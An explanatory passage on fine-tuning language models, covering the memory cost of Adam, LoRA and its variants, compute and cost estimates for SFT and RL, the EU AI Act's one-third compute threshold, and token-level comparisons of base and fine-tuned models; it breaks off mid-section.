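An 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training all of its weights with Adam takes about eight times as much. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual count:

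| What the program stores for each weight | Bytes | Total for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average gradient, in 32 bits | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average squared gradient, in 32 bits | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

The program needs the 32-bit copy because rounding the result to 16 bits can erase a very small step. A top data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the job doesn't fit on one.

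The total depends on the number formats used. *BAdam* (2024) counts 18 bytes per weight because it assumes 32-bit gradients. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 8 to 10 bytes for versions of AdamW that keep the two averages in 16 bits, which would reduce the total for the 8-billion-weight model to between 64 and 80 GB.

These totals exclude *activations*, the numbers that the program stores during the forward pass for use in backpropagation. Activations take more memory as batches get larger and texts get longer. The program can save memory by discarding many of them and recalculating them when needed, but this takes extra time.

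### LoRA and QLoRA

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory by leaving the original weights alone. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. For each matrix of weights $W$, the program trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses the *rank* $r$ and the scaling number $\alpha$.

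In the toy update by plain gradient descent, every row of weights changed by a multiple of the final vector (1, 2). The multipliers were −0.067 for "brilliant", 0.076 for "unclear" and −0.009 for "long", so three multipliers and one row of two numbers describe all six changes. A matrix like this, whose rows are all multiples of one row, has rank 1. LoRA limits the total change over the whole training run to a sum of $r$ such matrices.

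The saving is small in the toy example but very large in a real model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 correction to it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model's output is initially unchanged. The program needs no gradients, higher-precision copies or Adam averages for the frozen weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, rank-8 corrections to every matrix come to about 22 million numbers, which take about 0.35 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen weights take another 16 GB. They also take up most of the memory when GPT-3 is trained with LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that LoRA cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is exactly two bytes for each of its 175 billion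 weights.

After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ once, and the model then runs as fast as the original. The developer can also keep the corrections in a separate file. A company serving hundreds of schools could load the original model once and apply a different small correction for each school.

*QLoRA*, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues published in 2023, also shrinks the frozen weights by storing each one in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values, along with a scaling number for each small block. The program converts a block back to 16 bits to multiply by it, passes gradients through it, and updates only $A$ and $B$. The rounding slightly changes the model, but $A$ and $B$ are trained with the rounded weights in place, so they can make up for some of the error. The frozen weights take about 4 GB in an 8-billion-weight model and about 33 GB in a 65-billion-weight model,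 which Li and colleagues note can be fine-tuned on a single 48 GB GPU.

### When LoRA matches full training

Early comparisons disagreed about how much training so few numbers hurts LoRA's performance. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported a more careful test on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The lab varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every setting, so that a poor choice of learning rate would not distort the results. For SFT, it used a general instruction dataset and a long-reasoning dataset, and measured loss instead of scores on particular tasks.

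LoRA with a high rank followed almost the same learning curve as full training. At lower ranks it matched the curve at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. The loss kept falling after that, but each further example helped less. LoRA also did worse than full training with large batches, and a higher rank didn't fix this. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem by using them.

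The choice of matrices mattered more than the number of trained weights. The original LoRA experiments corrected only the attention matrices, and many developers did the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab found that correcting only the feed-forward matrices, with 240 million trained weights, worked better than correcting only the attention matrices, with 250 million. Correcting both was no better than correcting the feed-forward matrices alone.

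One possible reason involves $K$, the similarity between prompts in the earlier update formula. This similarity is a sum over all the trained weights, and most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers. If LoRA covers those layers, $K$ is nearly the same as in full training, and so are the early updates.

LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full training. Its best rate was about ten times as high, and a fit across 14 models put the ratio at 9.8. The lab can't explain this ratio. A theoretical estimate would give 64 for a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. For runs of under about 100 updates, such as the school's 90, the lab suggests a ratio closer to 15. In a short run $B$ is still close to zero, so changes to $A$ have little effect.

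A developer who switched to LoRA and kept the old learning rate could easily conclude that LoRA learns poorly. *Learning Rate Matters*, a 2026 ICML paper, found a similar problem in research on improved versions of LoRA. It retested nine of them with carefully tuned learning rates and concluded that plain LoRA was already competitive and that poorly chosen rates had made the newer versions look better than they were.

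The ratio of ten may not hold for every setup. Thinking Machines Lab's scaling divides by $r$, which keeps the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that with other starting values and scaling, the best rate falls as the rank rises.

The results of Ilin and colleagues are less favourable to LoRA. At rank 8, LoRA averaged 61.1 percent on six arithmetic tests with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, against 65.7 percent for full training. With an 8-billion-weight model the gap was smaller, 73.2 against 74.9 percent. They ran each setting only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. With the larger model, they got better results than full training by updating only a small number of the original weights. Updating a random selection, equal in number to the LoRA weights, gave 77.8 percent,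 and updating those closest to zero gave 79.0 percent. Neither method beat full training with the smaller model.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In Thinking Machines Lab's RL experiments on maths problems, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports the same result for a 3-billion-weight model over 500 updates. The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full training.

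Thinking Machines Lab explains this by counting bits. In SFT, a typical dataset has a loss of about 1 bit per token, so memorising 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take around 10 million bits. That is an upper limit, since a model can learn the useful patterns without memorising every word. In RL with a right-or-wrong score, each sampled answer gives about 1 bit of feedback, whatever its length. The lab's run on one maths dataset used 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 corrections for Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million numbers, and earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight.

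By the same count, the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million sampled answers. The lab predicts that LoRA with a low rank could have reproduced this training, but didn't test it. The argument covers only methods that use a single score per answer. On-policy distillation scores every token, so it can supply far more information. For the school tool, capacity is hardly an issue with either method. Its 480 comments contain about 48,000 bits if they average 100 tokens, so even rank 1 has more than enough capacity.

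A low-rank correction can still fail in RL if it changes the wrong part of a matrix. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, has this problem. *Singular value decomposition* splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. PiSSA starts $B$ and $A$ from the largest pieces of the original matrix, so training changes those first. Zhu and colleagues argue that this suits SFT but not RL, which mostly leaves the largest pieces unchanged when every weight is trainable.

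They compared PiSSA with plain LoRA on a 1.5-billion-weight model, using three ranks and three learning rates, then repeated the test on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. PiSSA brought no clear gain. At the higher learning rates, training with PiSSA often collapsed, while plain LoRA was more stable. In another test, they let RL change only the half of the weights that contribute most to the largest pieces, and the model learned more slowly than with any other selection they tried. The PiSSA runs lasted only 200 updates on small models, so they don't rule PiSSA out for larger models or longer runs, but they are a good reason not to assume that a method tuned for SFT will help with RL.

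### How few trained numbers are enough

Researchers had asked how small the trained set could be even before LoRA existed. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze all the original weights $\theta_0$ and trained a short list of numbers, $v$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv$$

Here $P$ is a fixed random matrix that turns the short list $v$ into a change to every weight. Changing one number in $v$ moves all the weights at once, in random proportions fixed before training.

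In the toy example, a single knob is enough. Suppose the random pattern is (1, −1) for the row of "brilliant", (−1, 1) for "unclear" and (−1, −1) for "long". Setting the knob to 0.5 adds half of this pattern to the original weights. The logits become 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, and the probability of "unclear" rises from 0.245 to 0.488. With the opposite pattern, a setting of −0.5 would do the same. Almost any random pattern widens or narrows the gap between two logits, so one knob can usually correct one gap. Correcting several unrelated gaps takes several knobs. So if a job needs only a few hundred knobs, the original weights must already meet all but roughly a few hundred of its requirements.

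Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for the smallest number of adjustable values that reached 90 percent of the accuracy of full training. RoBERTa-Large, a model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing and 774 to judge whether two questions do. The older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers, and guessing gets about half of them right, so 90 percent of full accuracy is fairly easy to reach.

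The researchers pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement on six tasks every 10,000 updates. The number of knobs needed fell steadily, although pretraining included none of the six tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer knobs than smaller ones.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with models that write out solutions to maths problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix like this:

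$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the two largest singular components of $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix. Only the numbers $v_i$ change during training. Every matrix in the model can share the same $v_i$, so there can be as few as one number to train.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after GRPO training that adjusted 13 parameters. It scored 95 percent with 120 parameters. SFT with the same parameter counts reached only 83 and 84 percent.

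The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper gives two scores for the untrained model, 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table, so training the 13 numbers added either 15 points or about 3. Across six maths tests, the average score rose from 40.3 percent to 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 percent with full training. But Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from another paper, which may have tested the models differently.

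Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested the method on ten models and measured all the scores themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had little left to gain: even LoRA with tens of millions of trained numbers added only 2.9 points on the test MATH-500. That suggests that a low starting score inflated part of the earlier gain. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved much more:

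| Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 points |
| 256 | 16.9 points |
| 81 million (LoRA, rank 32) | 28.5 points |

Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models of similar size gained at most 1.9 points with four or fewer trained numbers. So the most striking results depend heavily on Qwen, whose developers pretrained it on data that improves its maths.

### How 13 numbers can steer billions

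At two bytes each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as the sentence "Show your working in full." That sentence contains no school mathematics, but adding it to a prompt can improve the answers of a model that already knows how to solve the problems and tends to skip steps. The 13 numbers probably work similarly. A small change in every layer, always in the same direction, can make one way of answering more likely, while the frozen weights still do the arithmetic.

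Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. This is consistent with their runs, where models with higher rewards also tended to write longer answers, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

Kulkarni and colleagues provide further evidence by training without gradients. Their program tried different values for the few trained numbers, counted how many training problems the model solved with each, and used the counts to choose the next values. Training a single number this way added 5.8 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500. The program's only feedback was the number of correct answers, so the methods for solving the problems must have come from the frozen weights. The search matched or beat GRPO with four or fewer trained numbers, but did worse with 64 and 256 because there were too many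 combinations to explore.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the same idea explains why SFT does badly with so few numbers. An example solution includes many choices that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as names, layout and phrasing, and the SFT loss counts them all. In RL, these details vary among correct answers to a problem, so the effects of these details tend to cancel over many samples, while whatever makes answers correct consistently raises the score.

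Tiny updates can add very little information that the frozen weights lack. At about 2 bits per trained number, 13 numbers could store about 26 bits. That is slightly too few for the four-digit prices of two lamps, which take just over 13 bits each.

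## Estimating the compute

The compute needed for fine-tuning depends mainly on the size of the model and how many tokens it processes during training. Fine-tuning usually takes little compute because it uses so few tokens. Training only 13 numbers in a model with 7 billion weights doesn't reduce the compute by a factor of hundreds of millions, because the program still has to run every example through the whole model and back.

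### Six operations per weight per token

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. In the forward pass, each weight takes two FLOP per token because the program multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total.

The backward pass takes four more. In the earlier toy example, the program multiplied the weight 0.4 by the gap 0.665 and added the result to the gradient that it passed back to the previous layer. It also multiplied the gap by the weight's input to get the gradient on the weight itself, which it adds to the gradients from the rest of the batch. With $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the total is therefore about

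$$C \approx 6ND$$

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, $N$ includes only the weights active for each token. $D$ is the total number of tokens the model processes across all passes, including prompt tokens that the developer masks out of the loss.

The formula leaves out the optimizer, which runs only once per update. With 16 examples of 500 tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take 48,000 FLOP per weight, and Adam adds roughly a dozen. The formula also leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another, which matters for long texts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues at Gnani.AI, 2026) describes adapting Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Nano to Indian languages. In the last SFT stage, with sequences of 131,072 tokens, each GPU performed 305 trillion FLOP per second and processed 7,304 tokens per second, which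 works out to about 42 billion FLOP per token. With 3.31 billion active weights, the formula gives only 20 billion. Attention over such long sequences accounts for most of the difference.

### From FLOP to hours and dollars

Suppose the developer of the school tool starts with a model of 8 billion weights, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer has collected 10,000 example comments from many schools and trains the model on them three times. Each example is 500 tokens long including the prompt, so the training covers 15 million tokens, one millionth of the pretraining total.

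To convert FLOP into time, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600}$$

An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit formats. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a job achieves. Raj and colleagues measured 31 to 33 percent during SFT on H200s, which have the same peak. At 30 percent and $2 per GPU-hour, the two jobs compare as follows:

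| | Pretraining | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 15 trillion | 15 million |
| FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPU-hours | 674,000 | 0.67 |
| Cost | $1.35 million | $1.35 |

The SFT job would take 40 minutes on one GPU, but the developer would need two to hold the 128 GB of weights, gradients and averages, which would cut the time to 20 minutes. Real jobs also take time to load the model and save the result.

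These are rough figures. Meta reported 1.46 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the model in this example and was trained on about the same amount of text. If all those hours went into the final run, utilisation was only about 14 percent.

Fine-tuning takes as much compute per token as pretraining. LoRA reduces this from 6 FLOP per weight to a little over 4, because the program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. It still has to pass gradients back through those weights to reach the small matrices in earlier layers. In the example, LoRA saves about 13 minutes, but the memory savings described earlier usually matter more.

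Running the model can easily take more compute than fine-tuning it. Reading a prompt requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per weight per token. But if the program processed the school tool's 1,500 tokens of instructions afresh for each of a million comments, it would use 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on them, or 33 times the compute of the SFT job.

### Why so few tokens can be enough

Fifteen million tokens can be enough for fine-tuning because the pretrained model can already write English and comment on essays. Fine-tuning only has to make some of the things it can write more probable. The same number of tokens would be too few to teach a randomly initialised model either skill.

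The best-known demonstration is LIMA, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, and went through them 15 times. By the formula above, this took about 1/124,000 of the compute used for pretraining. Human raters judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45 to 76 percent.

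Zhou and colleagues explained this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with users. Raters' preferences are weak evidence for this, because a confident style can impress them. In the same year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues showed that raters liked small models trained to imitate ChatGPT, although the imitation barely improved the models' factual accuracy.

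Later tests used problems with checkable answers. In the *s1* project of 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, and raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3 percent, one more correct answer out of 30. Qwen's maths-heavy pretraining may have helped too, so the result may not carry over to other models.

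Gnani's results also support the hypothesis in part. After only 40 steps of RL, accuracy on MATH, a set of school competition problems, rose from 48.7 to 84.8 percent. But the model solved 72.9 percent of the much harder AIME 2025 problems before RL, and RL raised that score by only 1.5 points. A model that good at AIME is very unlikely to have lacked the mathematics for half of MATH, so RL probably mainly changed how it presented its answers or whether it finished them.

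RL also damaged a format that the rewards didn't cover. When Raj and colleagues had the model extract answers from texts in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7 percent before RL to 91.7 percent after it. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers still in the right script, which suggests that the model could still read those languages, though those few questions may have been easier.

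Teaching the languages took far more text. Nemotron scored 40.6 percent on MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. Raising the score to 53.5 percent took 974 billion tokens of further pretraining, a little under half of them in Indian languages. No one has shown that a thousand examples could do the same, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect it, since the missing knowledge was not in the weights.

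It is harder to tell whether long RL runs can create abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models given many attempts at each problem solve at least as many problems as RL-trained versions. On this view, RL makes existing solutions more frequent. But *ProRL*, an Nvidia paper from the same year, reported that a small model trained with RL for over 2,000 steps solved some puzzles that its base model did not solve in any number of attempts tested.

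Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small transformers on human games from the site Lichess, fine-tuned them on lines of possible play, and then ran GRPO on puzzles with one correct solution. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. They sampled 128 chains of reasoning for each position to estimate the probability of each legal move before and after RL.

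On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5 percent, but it also strengthened wrong moves on many of them. So RL did more than strengthen the model's top-ranked moves, but a move that already had a 3 percent probability was not a new ability. The superficial alignment hypothesis works well for tone, format and well-covered skills but poorly for new languages, and it may also fail for long RL runs.

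### What developers have spent

Published figures confirm that post-training used very little compute until recently. OpenAI reported InstructGPT's compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), while DeepSeek reported GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s.

| Model | Pretraining | Added training | Added as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B, SFT only (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 4.9 | 0.13% |
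| InstructGPT 175B, RL (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 60 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Same base model as V3 | 147,000 | 5.5% |

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. This closely matches OpenAI's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table leaves out the 119,000 GPU-hours spent training DeepSeek-V3 to handle longer texts. The R1 figure includes 101,000 hours for R1-Zero (the version trained by RL alone), 5,000 for producing SFT data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. DeepSeek put the total at $294,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

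Gnani's budget is unusually detailed and shows how much "fine-tuning" can vary. The company's GPU-hours on H200s were:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the rows for 32,000 new tokens | 139 |
| Further pretraining on a broad mix of text | 25,147 |
| Further pretraining on higher-quality text | 4,988 |
| Further pretraining on long texts | 4,977 |
| SFT | 17,205 |
| RL | 763 |
| Total | 53,219 |

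Gnani's supervised fine-tuning took about 26,000 times as long as the school example because it used millions of examples in three stages. Only about 18 percent of the tokens in the last stage counted towards the loss, but the model had to process the rest too.

This table excludes Nvidia's pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens. At the speed of Gnani's broad pretraining stage, that would take about 645,000 GPU-hours. All of Gnani's training would be about 8 percent of that total, and its RL alone about 0.1 percent.

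The table also excludes failed runs, tests and experiments the company didn't release. Such work can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, they estimate shares of 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax over roughly the following year. Experiments add to the cost of small projects too. If the school tool's developer tries five learning rates on each of two versions of the data, the $1.35 job becomes a $13.50 one.

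### Why reinforcement learning can cost so much more

In RL the model has to write its own training answers, usually many for each problem, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The cost per token is also higher:

| Method | FLOP per weight per token | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6 | 1 |
| DPO | 8, including 2 for the reference model | 2 |
| RL, such as GRPO | 8, or 10 with a reference model | Often 8 to 64 |

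Suppose the developer trains the same 8-billion-weight model on 10,000 maths problems, with 16 answers to each and 8,000 tokens per answer. That makes 1.28 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per weight per token, the run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 114 times as much as the SFT job but only about 1/8,800 as much as pretraining.

The difference in GPU-hours is larger, because sampling uses GPUs inefficiently. During SFT, a GPU can multiply each weight by thousands of tokens at once. During sampling, the program produces each answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights from memory for every token. A few very long answers can also leave other GPUs idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT. For RL, they give 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At 10 percent, the example RL job takes 230 GPU-hours, about 340 times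 as many as the SFT job.

Some of that work produces no update. In one of Gnani's unreleased experiments, the model wrote groups of answers, and the training program then discarded 35 to 49 percent of the groups scored by automatic checkers because all the answers in each discarded group had the same score.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made it worthwhile to spend much more on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that they could give the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, that would cut the pretraining cost to $20 million. The estimate rests on limited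 data and varies between benchmarks, but it may explain why OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

RL then grew quickly. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1 percent of a fixed pretraining budget would match that budget in 6 to 10 months. Growth that fast has to slow once RL makes up most of the total, because further increases then require matching increases in total compute.

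Some developers now use about as much compute for fine-tuning as for pretraining, or more. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale". In February 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 1.5. Cursor said that it had scaled RL 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining. This is the clearest public example of fine-tuning that used more compute than pretraining, although Cursor did not publish the FLOP figures.

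Anthropic's recent figures limit the total compute but don't show how Anthropic divided it among the stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder clarified that this figure includes post-training and RL.

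Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't account for RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Radar Digital notes that the index scores came from different test setups. The gaps still suggest that training after pretraining contributed a lot, but they don't show how much compute it took.

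### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

A developer that pays for both stages has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. Shen and colleagues used their chess models to measure this trade-off. They took partly and fully pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, and ran RL on each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Their results fit the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

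Here $R$ is the proportion of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, $L$ is its pretraining loss, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL. The constant $C_{\text{ref}}$ is 10²⁰ FLOP. The function $f$ gives the score when $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$. If $f$ were 0.50 and $g$ were 0.06, a model would score 0.44 after 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL and 0.50 after 10²⁰.

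Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL.

When the compute budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL was inefficient on a weak model. The best share for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for the 20-million-weight model. When Shen and colleagues also used the formula to choose the best model size for each budget, the best RL share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million weights to 28 percent at 680 million.

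The answer also depended on the developer's goal. RL reliably raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often raised that chance more.

The 28 percent figure is not a reliable guide to commercial language models. A chess model needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each of its puzzles has one checkable solution. The researchers extrapolated only as far as 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/700 of the pretraining compute in the 8-billion-weight example. The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount to the score, which must stop being true as the score approaches its ceiling.

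The researchers repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-weight language model, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text and saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better results after RL, and more tokens predicted faster gains. This supports the general pattern outside chess, but the researchers tested only one model size, so the results can't establish the best split of compute between pretraining and RL. The study measures compute in FLOP, and RL uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, so a developer who pays for GPUs by the hour should probably give RL a smaller share than the formula suggests.

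### The European Union's one-third threshold

The same arithmetic now has legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documenting how they trained them. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If so, the company has a provider's duties, but only for its modification.

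For the 8-billion-weight model, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300,000 times the compute of the SFT job. Gnani's much larger effort used about 8 percent of the estimated compute for Nvidia's pretraining, so it would also fall well below the threshold. Training on the scale of Composer 1.5 would exceed it if the base model came from another company. The test doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changes, so a developer could train away a model's refusals with a few million tokens and remain far below the threshold.

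The guidelines allow companies to estimate compute either from GPU time, peak speed and utilisation, or from the number of weights and tokens. A company modifying a model often can't estimate the original model's compute because the maker hasn't published these figures. The Commission therefore set fallback values of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training an 8-billion-weight model on about 690 billion tokens would reach the lower value.

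## Measuring what changed in the probabilities and the weights

After a fine-tuning run, the developer has the model's weights from before and after training. The developer can run both versions on the same text to see how the probabilities changed, or subtract the old weights from the new ones to see how the weights changed. Subtraction requires no text, but the result is much harder to interpret.

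### Comparing two models token by token

The usual method takes an answer from the fine-tuned model, gives the base model the same prompt and answer, and records which next token the base model would have favoured at each position. Both models get the same earlier tokens at each position, so a difference at one position doesn't carry over to the next.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The chat version always wrote its most likely token. That token was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7 percent of positions, and it was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent. Two models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave similar results.

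The tokens outside the top three mostly affected style and safety, and included "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", which begin polite replies, warnings and refusals. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size were already the base model's first choices. The differences were largest near the start of an answer. Once an answer had begun with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue it fluently. Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

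These figures make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model is continuing a good answer whose opening it would probably not have produced. Even at 77.7 percent agreement, a 200-token answer has about 45 places where the base model would have ranked another token first, and any of them could have led to a different answer.

Comparing first choices also misses changes in probability. In the toy example, one update raised "unclear" from 0.245 to 0.388, but "brilliant" stayed in first place, so this position would count as unchanged. Peng and colleagues recorded such changes during GRPO training, in which probability kept shifting towards the top-ranked token. Training only on penalties for wrong answers slowed this shift but didn't stop it.

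The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* takes these changes into account. If $p$ is the base model's distribution, $q$ is the fine-tuned model's and $m$ is the average of the two, then

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. It is 0.013 after the first toy update and 0.043 after the second, which puts "unclear" ahead of "brilliant".

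Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team used this measure in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) to compare Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on AIME 2024 problems. One was trained with SimpleRL, which uses GRPO with fairly tight limits on each update, and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser limits and no KL penalty. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. A version trained with SFT differed from the base model at many more positions.

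Where the divergence was above 0.1, RL had mostly promoted tokens that were already likely. The RL-trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in more than 90 percent of these cases for SimpleRL and more than 80 percent for DAPO. Common words and reasoning terms changed most often, while digits and operators mostly stayed the same. Whether the probabilities changed depended more on the context than on the word. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models nearly agreed in most places where it appeared.

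The team then tested whether these few positions mattered. One model generated the answer, and the other supplied the next token wherever the two models differed by more than a set amount. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

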